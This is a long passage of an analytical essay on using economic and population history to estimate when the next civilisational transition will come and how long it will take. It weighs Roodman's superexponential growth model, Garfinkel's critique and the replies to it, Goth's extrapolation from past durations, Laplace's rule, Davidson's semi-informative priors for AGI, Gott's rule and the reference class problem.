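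That agreement adds little evidence, because Hanson and AI Impacts used much the same data. De Long has only five estimates between 10,000 and 3000 BCE, and they come from uncertain population figures. One authority he cites puts the population around 5000 BCE at about 40 million, which is eight times the usual estimate and more than De Long's own figure for 2000 BCE. If that figure were right, the doubling between 4000 and 3000 BCE might never have happened, and the acceleration due to farming would have come thousands of years earlier.

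## Extrapolating from history as one continuous acceleration

Hanson's model assumes that the growth rate stayed constant for thousands of years and then jumped. Other researchers see a single long acceleration in much the same figures, with the economy growing faster as it got bigger. On this view, farming and industry are bumps on one curve, and their durations are not separate observations because historians choose where each bump starts and ends. A forecaster who takes this view would extend the curve instead of comparing two cases.

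### Why the curve reaches infinity

The usual equation is

growth rate = s × y^B

Here y is the size of the world economy or population, s is a constant, and B measures how strongly the percentage growth rate depends on size. If B is 0, the rate is constant and growth is exponential. Any B above 0 gives superexponential growth, in which the rate rises as y grows. If B is 1, for example, the rate doubles when y doubles.

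It also implies that output becomes infinite at a finite date. Each time output doubles, the growth rate is multiplied by 2^B, so the next doubling takes 1/2^B as long, or 68% as long when B is 0.55. World output grew by about 3.6% a year in the 2010s. Starting from that rate, the next doubling would take 16 years, the one after it 11, and the one after that between 7 and 8. The doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them add up to 50 years, so output would become infinite around 2070. In general, the time left until then is 1/(B × the current growth rate).

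### More people, more ideas, more output

The usual explanation for a B above 0 is that ideas can be shared. Once one person thinks of a better plough design, every farmer can use it. A larger population has more people who might think of one, and for most of history the extra food from such improvements went into feeding more people, who then had more ideas.

Michael Kremer turned this into a testable model in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). He assumed that income per person stays near subsistence, because any surplus leads to more children, so population can grow only as fast as technology improves. If everyone is equally likely to have a useful idea, and each idea improves technology by a fixed percentage, then doubling the population doubles the rate at which technology improves and population grows, so B is 1. Kremer fitted the model to population estimates going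 back a million years. Roodman reports that Kremer got a B of 1.03 in one version and 1.22 in another that stopped at 1960.

The same thing can happen in an economy with several inputs. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, which together produce one unit of output a year. Over a generation, people invest enough to double all four. Doubling the first three doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output reaches four. People can now invest four times as much, which raises each input from two units to six and output ninefold, to 36.

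Robert Solow's standard growth model avoids this by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate regardless of output. When Roodman let every input depend on output, the modelled economy almost always exploded or decayed instead of growing steadily.

Explosive growth is possible even if ideas get harder to find. Roodman calculates from American data since 1930 that each doubling of technology cuts the gain from a given amount of research spending to about an eighth. In his example economy, a steady level of output would be stable only if each doubling cut the gain to less than a five-hundredth. But the example assumes that more output still leads to more people, which is no longer true in most of the world.

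### The doomsday date

In *Doomsday* (1960), von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted the equation to estimates of world population over the previous two thousand years. In the best fit, B was about 1 and population became infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Their subtitle said this would happen if population grew as it had for the last two millennia. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.* presented the article as an earnest warning, but Roodman takes the choice of a Friday the 13th as a sign that von Foerster and his colleagues were joking.

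They had a serious reason for preferring this equation to exponential growth, which assumes that contact between people makes no difference. If two isolated populations each grow by 1% a year, their total also grows by 1% a year. With B above 0, two populations grow faster once they merge, as they might if people copy one another's innovations.

In October 2026, five weeks before the predicted date of 13 November, the prediction is plainly wrong, but population kept up with it for a surprisingly long time. In 1987 Stuart Umpleby published "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" in *Science*. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found that population was still ahead in 1994, halfway to the predicted date. *End of the world in 2026?* estimates that population departed from the curve around 2000.

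The growth rate departed from the forecast much earlier than the population total did. It peaked at 2.1% in 1968 and has since halved. By 1994 the equation required growth of about 3% a year, roughly twice the actual rate. Population still matched the forecast that year only because it had been ahead of the curve before growth slowed. The growth rate is therefore a better check on a superexponential forecast than the total, which can stay close to the curve for decades after the process behind it has stopped.

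### Adding random shocks

Roodman's 2020 paper applies the equation to gross world product (GWP) from 10,000 BCE to 2019. He chose output over population because he considers it a better indicator of the capacity to innovate. His model is

dY = (sY^(1+B) + δY)dt + σ√(Y × Y^(1+B)) dW

The first part is the growth equation with an added term, δ, for gradual losses such as forgotten knowledge. The second part adds a random shock, dW, at every moment, scaled by σ. Shocks have lasting effects. For example, a plague that shrinks the economy also slows its later growth.

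Kremer's method attached a separate error to each period and left out these knock-on effects. Roodman compared the two methods on simulated histories in which he knew the true value of B. The estimates had a standard deviation of 0.05 with his method and 0.136 with Kremer's.

The shocks greatly affect when output explodes. Roodman plotted twenty simulated histories that all began with the estimated output of 10,000 BCE. In one, output exploded by 3000 BCE, while in others it still had not by 5000 CE.

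His preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Starting from actual output in 2019, the median date at which simulated output becomes infinite is 2047, with a standard error of about eight years. The probability that output never explodes came out at about 1 in 10^69, although he had hoped that random shocks would make an explosion possible but avoidable. That figure holds only if the model has the correct form, so it isn't suitable as a forecast.

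The date depends on which series he fits and how he samples it.

| Series fitted | B | Median explosion year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GWP since 10,000 BCE, one figure per decade after 1950 (preferred) | 0.55 | 2047 |
| GWP since 10,000 BCE, annual figures after 1950 | 0.43 | 2073 |
| GWP since 1 million BCE, one figure per decade after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 |
| GWP since 1 million BCE, annual figures after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |
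| Population since 10,000 BCE | 0.56 | 2175 |
| GWP per person since 10,000 BCE | 1.70 | 2028 |
| Income per person in France since 10,000 BCE | 0.95 | 2065 |

Roodman only mildly prefers the first row. He worries that annual figures mix short-term ups and downs into a very long trend and so bias B downwards. The population date is more than a century later than the preferred one, probably because the fall in birth rates departed so sharply from earlier history. The last two series fit the model badly.

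### Where the curve misses

On a graph with suitably stretched axes, a straight line passes close to every GWP estimate since 10,000 BCE, and the agricultural and industrial revolutions look like small deviations from it. Roodman tested whether this was true of the Industrial Revolution by fitting the model to data up to 1700 and simulating output in 1820. Actual output was at the 95th percentile of the simulations. When he repeated this for later dates, each time using only earlier data, output in 1870 and 1913 was again above the 90th percentile.

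The four observations since 1990 were all unusually low. If the model were right, high and low results would be scattered at random instead of coming in runs. A test for such runs also rejects the preferred fit (p = 0.007). Roodman concludes that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past, so even the most careful version of the smooth curve does not reduce industrialisation to a minor deviation.

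Roodman could not do the same test for farming. The fitting procedure often fails with only data from before about 1500, and the preferred series begins in 10,000 BCE, around the time farming did, so it has no earlier growth for comparison. Some fits add estimates back to a million BCE, but in one of them early humans had only a 2% chance of ever achieving explosive growth. Roodman accepts that we may have been lucky, but he also thinks a single equation may not be able to cover the time both before and after language.

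Recent growth is a bigger problem for the forecast. With Roodman's preferred estimates, the equation implies that growth should have more than tripled, from about 2% a year at 1960's level of output to 7% at 2019's. In his data, growth fell from about 5% a year in the 1960s to 3.6% in the 2010s. His median date of 2047 in effect assumes that growth immediately returns to the rate the equation implies. The calculation above, which starts from actual growth, gives about 2070 with the same B.

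Slate Star Codex's *1960: The Year The Singularity Was Cancelled* dates the end of the trend to about the same time. It plots how long the world economy took to double at each point in history and finds a nearly straight line that would have reached zero in the early twenty-first century if growth had not stopped accelerating.

The recent slowdown covers only about sixty of 12,000 years, but it may be better to weight periods by doublings of output than by years. A commenter under *Does economic history point toward a singularity* points out that if growth depends on the size of the economy, a period with more doublings counts for more. World output doubled about three times between 1960 and 2019, compared with between five and six times from 10,000 BCE to 1 CE, so by this measure the slowdown is a substantial part of the evidence.

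### What Roodman takes the infinity to mean

Roodman treats the model's prediction of infinite output as a sign that it has left the range of conditions in which it works, not as a forecast. He notes that the model assumes new ideas spread instantly and that people's rates of saving and investment stay fixed as circumstances change. It also leaves out the economy's dependence on a limited flow of energy from the sun and the earth's interior.

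Output would still grow enormously after allowing for the first of these, but the last could reverse the result. In one simulation, Roodman added natural resources that renew slowly and that economic activity uses up. The resources brought the takeoff forward by about a thousand years, but then ran out, and output collapsed almost to nothing.

He concludes that an economy whose growth depends on its size is unstable and could shoot up or crash. He thinks AI is the most plausible cause of another explosion. On this reading, the date 2047 means little by itself, because the omitted factors would matter well before output became infinite.

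He also argues against simply assuming that growth will stay steady. Economists have no simple theory of why American income per person has grown so steadily since 1820. One proposal is that population growth sets the pace, but American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s while income growth barely changed. Without a good explanation, it is hard to rule out either that the steadiness is temporary or that it will last, though two centuries is a long time for a temporary deviation.

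### How good the early figures are

All of these models depend on estimates of output from times with hardly any records. Published figures for early world population rarely differ by more than 30%, but Roodman explains that this is largely because historians copy and adjust one another's work. A database that climate researchers use gives much wider margins of error: 25% for 1700, 75% for 1 CE and 100% for 10,000 BCE.

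Estimates of income per person before 1500 are mostly guesswork. Roodman assumed $400 a year in 10,000 BCE, which is Angus Maddison's estimate of subsistence income. For most later dates up to 1500, Roodman assumed that income rose and fell with population. His series therefore has income falling slightly between 1300 and 1400, although historians think the Black Death raised incomes in Europe.

The oldest figures are even less reliable. One of the three population figures behind Hanson's hunting era, half a million people, comes from a 1984 paper by Kenneth Weiss. Roodman multiplied the inhabited area given in that paper by the population density it gives and got 9.65 million. When he wrote to Weiss about the discrepancy, Weiss readily assumed that the paper contained an error.

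To see how much such errors matter, Roodman lowered all his GWP figures, the earlier ones more, and then raised them in the same way. B stayed between 0.49 and 0.62, and the median explosion year between 2043 and 2050. That is reassuring if the early estimates are all too high or all too low. But growth rates depend on the ratio between one estimate and the next, so a single wrong figure in the middle of the series could change the results more.

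### Garfinkel's critique

In *Does economic history point toward a singularity* (2020), Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, examined the claim that growth rose roughly in proportion to the size of the world economy from the start of farming until the twentieth century. He found the early data too unreliable to support it.

The estimates for 1 CE are especially important. Paul Christiano pointed out in the comments that world output grew about fivefold between 1 CE and 1700. At that pace, it would have grown 13,000-fold in the ten thousand years before 1 CE. In Roodman's series it grew only 49-fold, so if the figures are right, growth must have sped up.

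But suppose output in 1 CE was 75% higher than Roodman's estimate, at the top of the margin of error for population. Output would then have grown 86-fold in the ten thousand years before 1 CE and doubled between 1 CE and 1500, which are almost identical annual growth rates. One error of a plausible size would remove the acceleration between the start of farming and 1500. Christiano accepted that the evidence from this period was probably too noisy to use.

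Garfinkel also fitted the equation to population data up to 1700 and got a range for B of roughly −0.2 to 0.5. That range excludes 1, which would mean proportional growth, but includes 0, which would mean constant growth.

His other evidence comes from radiocarbon dating. Archaeologists roughly estimate a region's population in each period by counting the dated remains. Several of these records show a burst of rapid growth between 10,000 BCE and 1 CE, at different times in different regions, and researchers usually link it to the start of intensive farming. If growth in each region accelerated suddenly at a different date, the world total would look smooth even though no region had grown smoothly.

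Garfinkel also doubts that one equation could describe such different societies. The number of foragers may have depended mainly on human evolution, and the number of farmers on clearing land and improving crops. Industrial economies had fossil fuels and organised research. The arrival of potatoes and maize from the Americas also contributed a lot to the rise in population after 1500, and a fitted curve would include the effect of this single event in the trend.

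### The replies

Roodman replied that any B above 0 leads to an explosion, so rejecting a B of 1 shows only that Kremer's version was wrong. Roodman's own estimate of 0.55 is just outside Garfinkel's range. This is a good answer to the claim about proportional growth, but Garfinkel's range also includes 0. Data from before 1700 cannot distinguish slow acceleration from none, so the case for a B above 0 depends heavily on data from the last few centuries.

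Christiano argued that discarding bad data removes evidence of acceleration before 1500, but also some of the evidence against a smooth curve. The choice then depends on which description is more plausible to begin with, and he prefers continuous growth with random variation to a series of separate growth rates, which requires more parameters. He added that growth since 1500, where the data are better, sped up over several centuries and fits a model of three constant growth rates very badly. Garfinkel replied that a jump could take a few hundred years, especially in world totals that combine countries at different stages.

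Christiano noted that the regional bursts in the radiocarbon evidence coincide with different events, and that continuous growth with enough random variation produces similar records. He also distrusts the method when people are changing how they live and what they leave behind. Farming changed both, so the method is least reliable during the shift to farming, the period most relevant here.

Both sides made concessions. Christiano agreed that farming could have caused a real jump, because food production could grow quickly once it was large relative to foraging. Roodman called the radiocarbon research his favourite part of Garfinkel's work and said that growth may be best seen as episodic. Holden Karnofsky, writing on Cold Takes, still thinks the past fits acceleration reasonably well, though ambiguously.

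I think the evidence favours a distinct break for industry, since Roodman's own test found one. It leaves the question open for farming. A forecaster can therefore treat industrialisation as a separate event, but would still have only one reasonably well-measured case.

### Why the choice matters for a prior

Growth can eventually explode whether it comes in jumps or follows a smooth curve. Roodman points out that if each of Hanson's growth modes lasts about eight doublings and is a hundred times as fast as the one before, it lasts only a hundredth as long. An endless series of such modes would therefore also end on a finite date.

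The choice makes much more difference to how long the next transition would take. On a smooth curve with a B of 0.55, a tenfold rise in the growth rate always takes about 2.4 times output's doubling time at the starting rate. Starting from growth of 3.6% a year, that is about 45 years, and growth reaches only about 7% after the first 25. In Hanson's model, most of a much larger acceleration happens within about three years, or even a few weeks.

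A smooth curve would also give more warning. It meets Christiano's condition for a slow takeoff if B is 2 or less, because each doubling is then at least a quarter as long as the one before.

Christiano suggests a rule for timing that does not depend on the exact shape of the curve. He thinks significant accelerations happen somewhat at random, typically after a small number of doublings, so each doubling brings a real chance of another acceleration. Output doubles about every 20 years, so by this rule an acceleration this century is quite possible. He says history's implication for whether one will happen soon is "maybe, maybe not", and he would lower the chance somewhat because growth has been slow for decades.

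That rule treats past accelerations as examples of something that keeps happening. If they had unrelated causes, as Garfinkel suspects, they are a much weaker guide to whether another is coming. Roodman puts significant weight on the possibility that there will be no more. But he also argues that even a little confidence in the accelerating model should raise a forecaster's estimate of the probability of extreme outcomes, because they are so much more likely under that model than under a conventional forecast.

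The slowdown in growth since the 1960s is strong evidence against a smooth curve, which requires the growth rate to rise as the economy expands. It is much weaker evidence against a coming jump, because a jump can follow a long period of steady growth.

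## Turning two or three durations into a probability

Hanson's and Roodman's models depend on estimates of world output that are mostly guesswork before 1500. A forecaster can avoid these estimates by starting from the few dates and durations that historians roughly agree on. The arithmetic is then short enough to check by hand, but the answers depend heavily on assumptions that two or three cases cannot test.

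### Repeating the last ratio

The simplest approach assumes that each transition is shorter than the one before by a constant factor. If the last two took D₁ and D₂ years, the next will take

D₃ = D₂ × (D₂ / D₁) = D₂² / D₁

In *The next technological revolution could come this century*, Goth estimates the length of the next transition by assuming that durations keep shrinking by the same factor. If the transition to farming took 2,000 years and the transition to industry took 80, that factor is 25, and the next transition would take 80/25, or about 3 years.

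He treats waits the same way. The first is 2,900 centuries, from the appearance of *Homo sapiens* to the start of farming. The second is 88 centuries, from the end of the shift to farming in its original location to the start of industry. The next transition should begin 88²/2,900, or 2.7 centuries, after industry did. Goth dates the start of industry to 200 years ago, so the next transition would begin about 70 years from now.

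The formula squares the industrial figure, so doubling that figure quadruples the result, while doubling the farming figure halves the result. The table gives the predicted length of the next transition in years. Its inputs are durations from the range of archaeological and economic estimates, plus Goth's low alternative of 200 years for farming.

| Industry took | Farming took 200 years | 1,000 years | 2,000 years | 4,000 years |
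| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80 years | 32 | 6.4 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| 160 years | 128 | 26 | 13 | 6.4 |
| 240 years | 288 | 58 | 29 | 14 |
| 270 years | 365 | 73 | 36 | 18 |

Goth tests only one change, shortening the farming transition from 2,000 years to 200. This raises his answer to about 30 years, which he calls "not a huge difference". That is fair if the question is whether history rules out a transition within a lifetime. But the dating of British industrialisation is at least as uncertain, and it matters more. If farming took 200 years and industrialisation took 240 or 270, transitions have been getting longer, and the formula predicts that the next will be longer still.

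The predicted date also depends heavily on how the earlier waits are measured. If industry began in 1760 instead of 200 years ago, the next transition was due in about 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release. Other choices are just as defensible and give very different dates. If the second wait is measured from when farming had finished spreading, it lasted 58 centuries, and the next transition should have begun more than 80 years ago. If the first wait began two million years ago, as Hanson assumes, the next transition is about 160 years overdue.

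The waits also can't keep shrinking by a constant factor for long. If each were 33 times shorter than the last, they would fall from 2.7 centuries to 8 years and then to three months, and infinitely many transitions would follow within about eight and a half years of the next one. Roodman's curve similarly has output becoming infinite in a finite time.

Goth acknowledges most of this. He describes the note as quickly written, calls the constant factor "non-obvious" and says these priors "probably aren't actually useful for forecasting". He chose a shrinking sequence partly because a growing population should make technology advance faster, and he admits that this adds information to what is supposed to be a bare prior. He concludes only that history doesn't rule out a transition this century that takes a few years. The calculation supports that conclusion, since one plausible set of inputs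 is enough to show that such a transition is possible, but it doesn't establish how probable one is.

### Two durations with no trend

To get a probability, a forecaster could ignore the trend and treat each duration as a random draw from the same distribution. On that assumption, the farming transition took longer than the industrial one by chance. The calculation below is the author's, not Goth's.

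Durations can differ by large factors and cannot be negative, so it is easier to work with their logarithms and assume that these follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. The natural logarithms of 2,000 and 80 are 7.60 and 4.38. Their average is 5.99, the logarithm of 400. The estimated standard deviation, s, is the difference between the two logarithms divided by √2, or 2.28.

The next logarithm will differ from 5.99 for two reasons. It varies around the true mean with variance σ², and 5.99 is an average of only two draws, which has variance σ²/2 around the same mean. The difference between them therefore has variance 1.5σ². Replacing the unknown σ with its estimate s gives a scale of s√1.5, or 2.79.

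That estimate of σ is very poor, so the forecast must allow for the true value being much larger or smaller. The standard reference prior treats every possible mean as equally likely in advance, and every order of magnitude of σ as equally likely. *Higher Accuracy for Bayesian and Frequentist Inference* (2008) describes priors of this kind as common defaults for normal models. With two observations, the result is a *t*-distribution with one degree of freedom, also called a Cauchy distribution:

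P(next duration < y) = 1/2 + (1/π) arctan((ln y − 5.99) / 2.79)

| Length of next transition | Chance that it is shorter |
| --- | --- |
| 1 day | 7% |
| 1 year | 14% |
| 10 years | 21% |
| 25 years | 25% |
| 80 years | 33% |
| 400 years | 50% |
| 2,000 years | 67% |
| 6,500 years | 75% |
| 300,000 years | 87% |

The median is 400 years, and the middle half of the distribution runs from about 25 years to 6,500. The distribution gives a 21% chance of a transition in under ten years. Two thirds of that chance comes from durations of less than a year, including one third from durations of less than a day, which is why it looks high for a method that assumes no acceleration. The distribution also gives a 13% chance that the next transition will take longer than our species has existed. Ruling out durations below one year and above 10,000 years reduces the chance of a transition in under ten years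 to about 11%.

The choice of durations matters less here than in Goth's formula. If industry took 240 years instead of 80, the chance of a transition in under ten years falls from 21% to 13%. If industry took 80 years and farming took 4,000, the chance rises to 22%. The lowest chance from the durations in the earlier table is 1.6%, with farming at 200 years and industry at 240.

The table's one in three chance that the next transition takes less than 80 years does not depend on the normal distribution or the reference prior. If three durations come from the same distribution in no particular order, the third is equally likely to be the shortest, the middle one or the longest, and 80 years is the shorter of the two earlier durations. This assumes that the next transition is comparable to the earlier ones, and two durations can establish little more without further assumptions.

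### Why two durations cannot reveal a trend

A straight line fits any two points exactly, so plotting the logarithms can't show whether the drop from 2,000 to 80 years reflects a trend, chance or both. Even if durations had no trend, the second would be shorter than the first half the time. A shorter second duration therefore only doubles the odds that durations always shrink, relative to the view that they vary at random.

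Goth's figure of three years also has no margin of error, and one can't be estimated from the data. Fitting a line's height and slope takes both durations, which leaves none to measure how far individual transitions stray from the line, so that distance has to be assumed. If transitions typically stray by a factor of three, the next one has a roughly two in three chance of taking between 11 weeks and 47 years, and a 66% chance of taking less than ten years.

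So the same two durations give a 21% probability of a transition in under ten years if we assume no trend, and about 66% if we assume one. The reason to expect shrinking durations has to come from other evidence or theory, such as Hanson's rule that a transition takes less time than the old economy needed to double. A third independent case would help much more than better dates for the first two.

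### Counting person-years

Goth also considers measuring history in person-years, where one person-year is one person living for one year. He supposes that transitions arrive as a Poisson process, which means every person-year has the same small chance of starting one, whatever happened before. In the early days of farming, when the world had 5 million people, a billion person-years took 200 years. With 8 billion people, they take about six weeks.

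This gives a reason for waits to shrink by a constant factor. If the population's growth rate is proportional to its size, as in Kremer's model, then the population at time t is

P(t) = 1 / (c(T − t))

where c is a constant and T is the date at which the population would become infinite. Adding up P(t) over time shows that every N person-years cut the time left until T by the same proportion. If a transition takes N person-years on average, each wait should therefore be shorter than the last by a roughly constant factor. Goth found this with numerical simulations, but it follows directly from the equation.

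The argument stopped applying when population growth peaked in 1968. When population is nearly level, person-years accumulate at a steady rate and the waits no longer shrink, so the argument does not support Goth's final step of dividing by 33 once more. It also does not support his remark that we are "almost due" a revolutionary technology, because in a Poisson process with a known rate, a long wait does not bring the next event any closer. Waits also vary widely. About one in ten is less than a tenth of the average and one in ten is more than 2.3 times the average, so the ratio of two waits is weak evidence of how fast they are shrinking.

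Person-years still make more sense for measuring the wait before a transition than for measuring how long the transition lasts. During the wait, a thousand people can look for a better way to grow food at the same time. Much of a transition has to happen in order, and doubling the population would not halve the time those steps take. Wheat produces one generation a year however many farmers sow it, and factory owners could not lay out their buildings around electric motors until the motors existed.

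The shift to farming took 2,000 years among 5 million people, or 10 billion person-years. Industrialisation took 80 years in a world of about a billion people, or 80 billion person-years, so by this measure it was eight times as long. The comparison is crude, because local durations should be multiplied by local populations. If person-years were the right measure of a transition's length, these figures would imply that the next one will last between one and ten years. That range is hard to trust because so much of the work cannot be done in parallel.

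### Laplace's rule

An older method for estimating the timing of the next transition needs no past transitions. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace wanted to know how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen on each of the last n days. He assumed that each day has the same unknown chance of a sunrise, and that every value of this chance between 0 and 1 was equally likely before any observations. The answer is (n + 1)/(n + 2). By the same reasoning, if something has not happened in any of n trials, its chance of happening on the next is 1/(n + 2).

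Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, applied this rule to AGI. The field of AI dates from 1956, so by 2020 there had been 64 years of failure and the chance of success in the next year was 1/66. The chance of failing in all of the following 16 years is

65/66 × 66/67 × … × 81/82 = 65/82

which is 79%, leaving about 20% for AGI by 2036.

Davidson gives this calculation mainly to show what is wrong with it. The same rule, applied in 1956, gives a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and 91% in the first ten. These probabilities start so high that they are still too high after 64 failures. They also depend on the length of a trial. The chance of success in the first ten years is 83% with two-year trials and 99% with monthly trials.

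Laplace's rule also implies that success will come eventually. *J. B. S. Haldane’s Rule of Succession* (2023) explains that the rule gives zero probability to any claim about all future cases, including the claim that the failures will go on for ever. In 1932, the biologist J. B. S. Haldane proposed a different rule that avoids this problem. Davidson handles it separately by assigning a 10% probability, in his central estimate, to AGI being impossible.

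### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Davidson's main repair is to replace Laplace's initial 50% with a figure that a reasonable person might have chosen before the work began. If p is this first-trial probability and n is the number of failures so far, the chance of success on the next trial is

1 / (1/p + n)

Laplace's rule is the case where p is 1/2. If p is 1/300, the chance starts at 1/300 in 1956 and falls only to 1/364 after 64 failures, so the forecast depends almost entirely on p. Davidson's full formula replaces n with n/v, where v controls how much each failure counts. He prefers v between 0.5 and 1, and mostly uses 1.

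A commenter under *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines* objects that a "first trial" is not clearly defined, so it cannot have a sensible probability. But when v is 1, a first-trial probability of 1/N means even odds of success within N − 1 trials, so a forecaster can instead ask how long a project like this would take to have an even chance of succeeding. A p of 1/300 means about 300 years. The objection is stronger against the assumption of a constant chance, because nobody could have built AGI in 1957. Davidson also tried models in which several steps had to happen in order. These gave much lower chances in the early years, but after about fifty years their estimates were within a factor of two of the simpler model's.

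He chose p by looking at four reference classes.

| Reference class | First-trial probability per year | How informative Davidson finds it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ambitious technology that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3,000; 1/300 is conservative and 1/50 optimistic | Most |
| Developments that transform work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
| High-impact technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or more strictly below 1/300 | Weakly |
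| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

He has the best data on the conjectures, which he considers the least relevant. For the first class, he lists 11 successful projects with a median completion time of 75 years. The list leaves out fields that failed, and he tries to adjust for that with his conservative estimate. He settles on a range of 1/1,000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his best guess, and thinks a reasonable person could differ by a factor of three or more on any of the figures.

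With p at 1/300 and one trial a year, AGI had a 4% chance of arriving by 2036. Counting trials by growth in research effort raises this to 8%, and counting them by growth in computing power raises it to about 15%, because both were increasing quickly. Davidson's overall estimate is 8% by 2036 (range 1% to 18%) and 20% by 2100 (range 5% to 35%).

His method, like Gott's, requires choosing how to measure time. Someone could argue that the count should start in 5000 BCE because people have always tried to automate their work. If every year counts equally, this adds nearly 7,000 years without success and cuts the estimate from 4% to 0.2%. If each year is instead weighted by world population, the whole period from 5000 BCE to 1956 counts as only 168 years at the average population since 1956, and the estimate is 2.9%. Weighting by economic growth gives 2.7%.

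The second reference class is the closest to civilisational transitions. Davidson assumes that two transformative developments have occurred, and that the chance of one in any year is proportional to that year's technological progress. The resulting annual chance of 1 in 130 is an upper limit for AGI, since AGI is only one of the things that might transform society, but it could serve as the estimate itself for a transition from any cause. If constant, it gives about a 44% chance over the 74 years from 2026 to 2100. This figure again depends on counting exactly two past events.

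The framework deliberately ignores how good AI systems are. Davidson calculated that if AGI had still not arrived by 2025, his central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 would fall from 8.0% to 4.6%. Yet in the five years to 2025, chatbots went from a curiosity to a product that a large share of American adults had used. Because the estimate falls despite that progress, the framework is at most a starting point, which is how Davidson presents it.

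### Gott's rule

In *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects*, Gott (1993), the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a way to predict how long something will last from its age alone. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, Caves (2000), recounts how the idea began. Gott visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. He reasoned that nothing was special about the timing of his visit, so there was a 50% chance that it came during the middle half of the Wall's existence. At the start of that middle half, with a quarter of its life over, the Wall would have three times its age left, and at the end, with three quarters over, it would have a third of its age left. Gott therefore gave the Wall a 50% chance of lasting between 2⅔ and 24 more years, and it came down after 20.

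In general, the chance that something will last for at least another Y times its present age is 1/(1 + Y). The 95% confidence range for its remaining duration is 1/39 to 39 times its present age.

The industrial era was 266 years old in 2026, counting from 1760. Gott's rule gives it even odds of lasting another 266 years and a 22% chance of ending by 2100, whether through a new transition or a collapse. Applying the rule to person-years instead of calendar years moves the even-odds date from the late 23rd century to the early 22nd. By rough population figures, people have lived about 660 billion person-years since 1760, and 8 billion people will live as many again in about 80 years. A comment under *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* makes the related point that if the number of people interested in when AGI will arrive grows exponentially, a typical one of them lives only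 one doubling before it arrives.

Gott later tested his rule on the 313 world leaders in power on the day his article appeared. In *Space Longevity*, he reports that the 95% range was right in 94.55% of cases, with one leader still in office. The test was a success, but it covered a large group of leaders at an arbitrary moment, some newly in office and others near the end. It does not show that the rule gives sensible odds for a particular case we know more about.

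Caves gives several examples of this. Gott's rule gives a woman celebrating her 50th birthday a one in three chance of living past 150. If an excited atom decays at random with a known average lifetime, its expected remaining lifetime is the same however long it has already lasted, so the forecast should ignore its age. Likewise, if transitions were a Poisson process with a known rate, the time since the last one would not help forecast the next.

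Caves argues that "a random visit probably falls in the middle half" does not imply "this Wall, which is eight years old, is probably in its middle half". The second statement needs a prior for how long such things last. Learning something's age rules out total durations shorter than that age but doesn't change the relative odds of the longer ones. A sequel, *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008), concludes that nothing justifies "indiscriminate use" of the rule.

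Lindy's law, a rule of thumb among technologists, holds that a technology's expected remaining life is proportional to its age. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024) cites Toby Ord's argument that this pattern arises from many mechanisms and can guide forecasters who have little information about lifespans.

Gott's rule and Laplace's give nearly the same odds when the trials are short compared with the age. Davidson objects that both leave out what we already know about how long similar things last. Someone using either rule would expect a month-old building to stand for one more month, although most buildings last longer than that. In Davidson's framework, a low first-trial probability has the same effect as adding years to the age. Suppose someone in 1760 had given the industrial era even odds of lasting as long as the 8,800 years before it. The chance of it ending by 2100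 is then below 1%, instead of 22%.

Caves's correction also lowers the chance of a fast transition. Suppose the next transition began with ChatGPT in late 2022 and was still under way in October 2026. That rules out durations below about four years, which accounted for most of the probability of a very fast transition. The chance that it finishes within ten years of starting falls from 21% to 4% if durations have no trend, and from 66% to 28% if they shrink as Goth assumes, with transitions straying from his trend line by a factor of three.

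## Why past durations may mislead

All of these calculations depend on the next transition being the same kind of event as the transitions to farming and industry. More accurate dates for those transitions would not show that it is, and historians still disagree by more than a century about how long industrialisation took.

### Which cases to count

Any event belongs to many classes, and its probability can depend on which one a forecaster uses. The chance that the next transition lasts less than 80 years is about one in three if it is classed with the transitions to farming and industry, but much higher if it is classed with the falls in birth rates that began after 1930, which took about 50 years or less on average. Both classes contain large changes in how people live, and we cannot choose between them by counting cases.

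Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that versions of it affect all the main interpretations of probability, including the one that treats probability as a degree of belief, although people usually associate it only with defining probability as a frequency within a class. Calling the one in three a "prior" therefore doesn't avoid the problem, because someone still has to decide which similarities matter.

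Robin Hanson has reached very different answers by using different reference classes. In 2008, he used his growth modes to suggest that the world was perhaps overdue for a transition. In a later interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he compared the AI boom of the time with earlier ones and thought human-level AI was probably at least a century away. The two views are most compatible if something other than AI causes the next transition.

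A forecaster with thousands of predictions to make can check which reference classes work well. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical tools can greatly reduce the problem of choosing a class in that situation, but cannot solve it for an individual case. The next transition is an individual case, so the choice of class has to rest on an argument about why farming and industry took as long as they did. This seems to me a serious objection to any precise probability, though farming and industry may still be the best comparison we have.

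### Lists of turning points

Counting more events is one way to get more cases. In 1947, the French writer François Meyer described a law of acceleration in human history, and Roodman thinks he may have been the first to do so. Meyer marked four upswings in development, in 4500 BCE, 550 BCE, 1100 CE and 1750 CE. The gaps between them are about 3,950, 1,650 and 650 years, so they shrink by factors of 2.4 and 2.5. Dividing by 2.5 again gives a gap of 260 years, which would put the next upswing in about 2010.

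That looks impressive because neural networks began to overtake older AI methods soon after 2010, but other lists give other dates. *Exploration of Historical Transitions with Simple Analogies and Empirical Event Rates* (LePoire, 2019) lists six transitions: to farming, civilisation, commercial markets, capitalism, industry and sustainability. Hanson named four in his 2008 debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, starting with the first animal brains. The table applies Meyer's arithmetic to each list.

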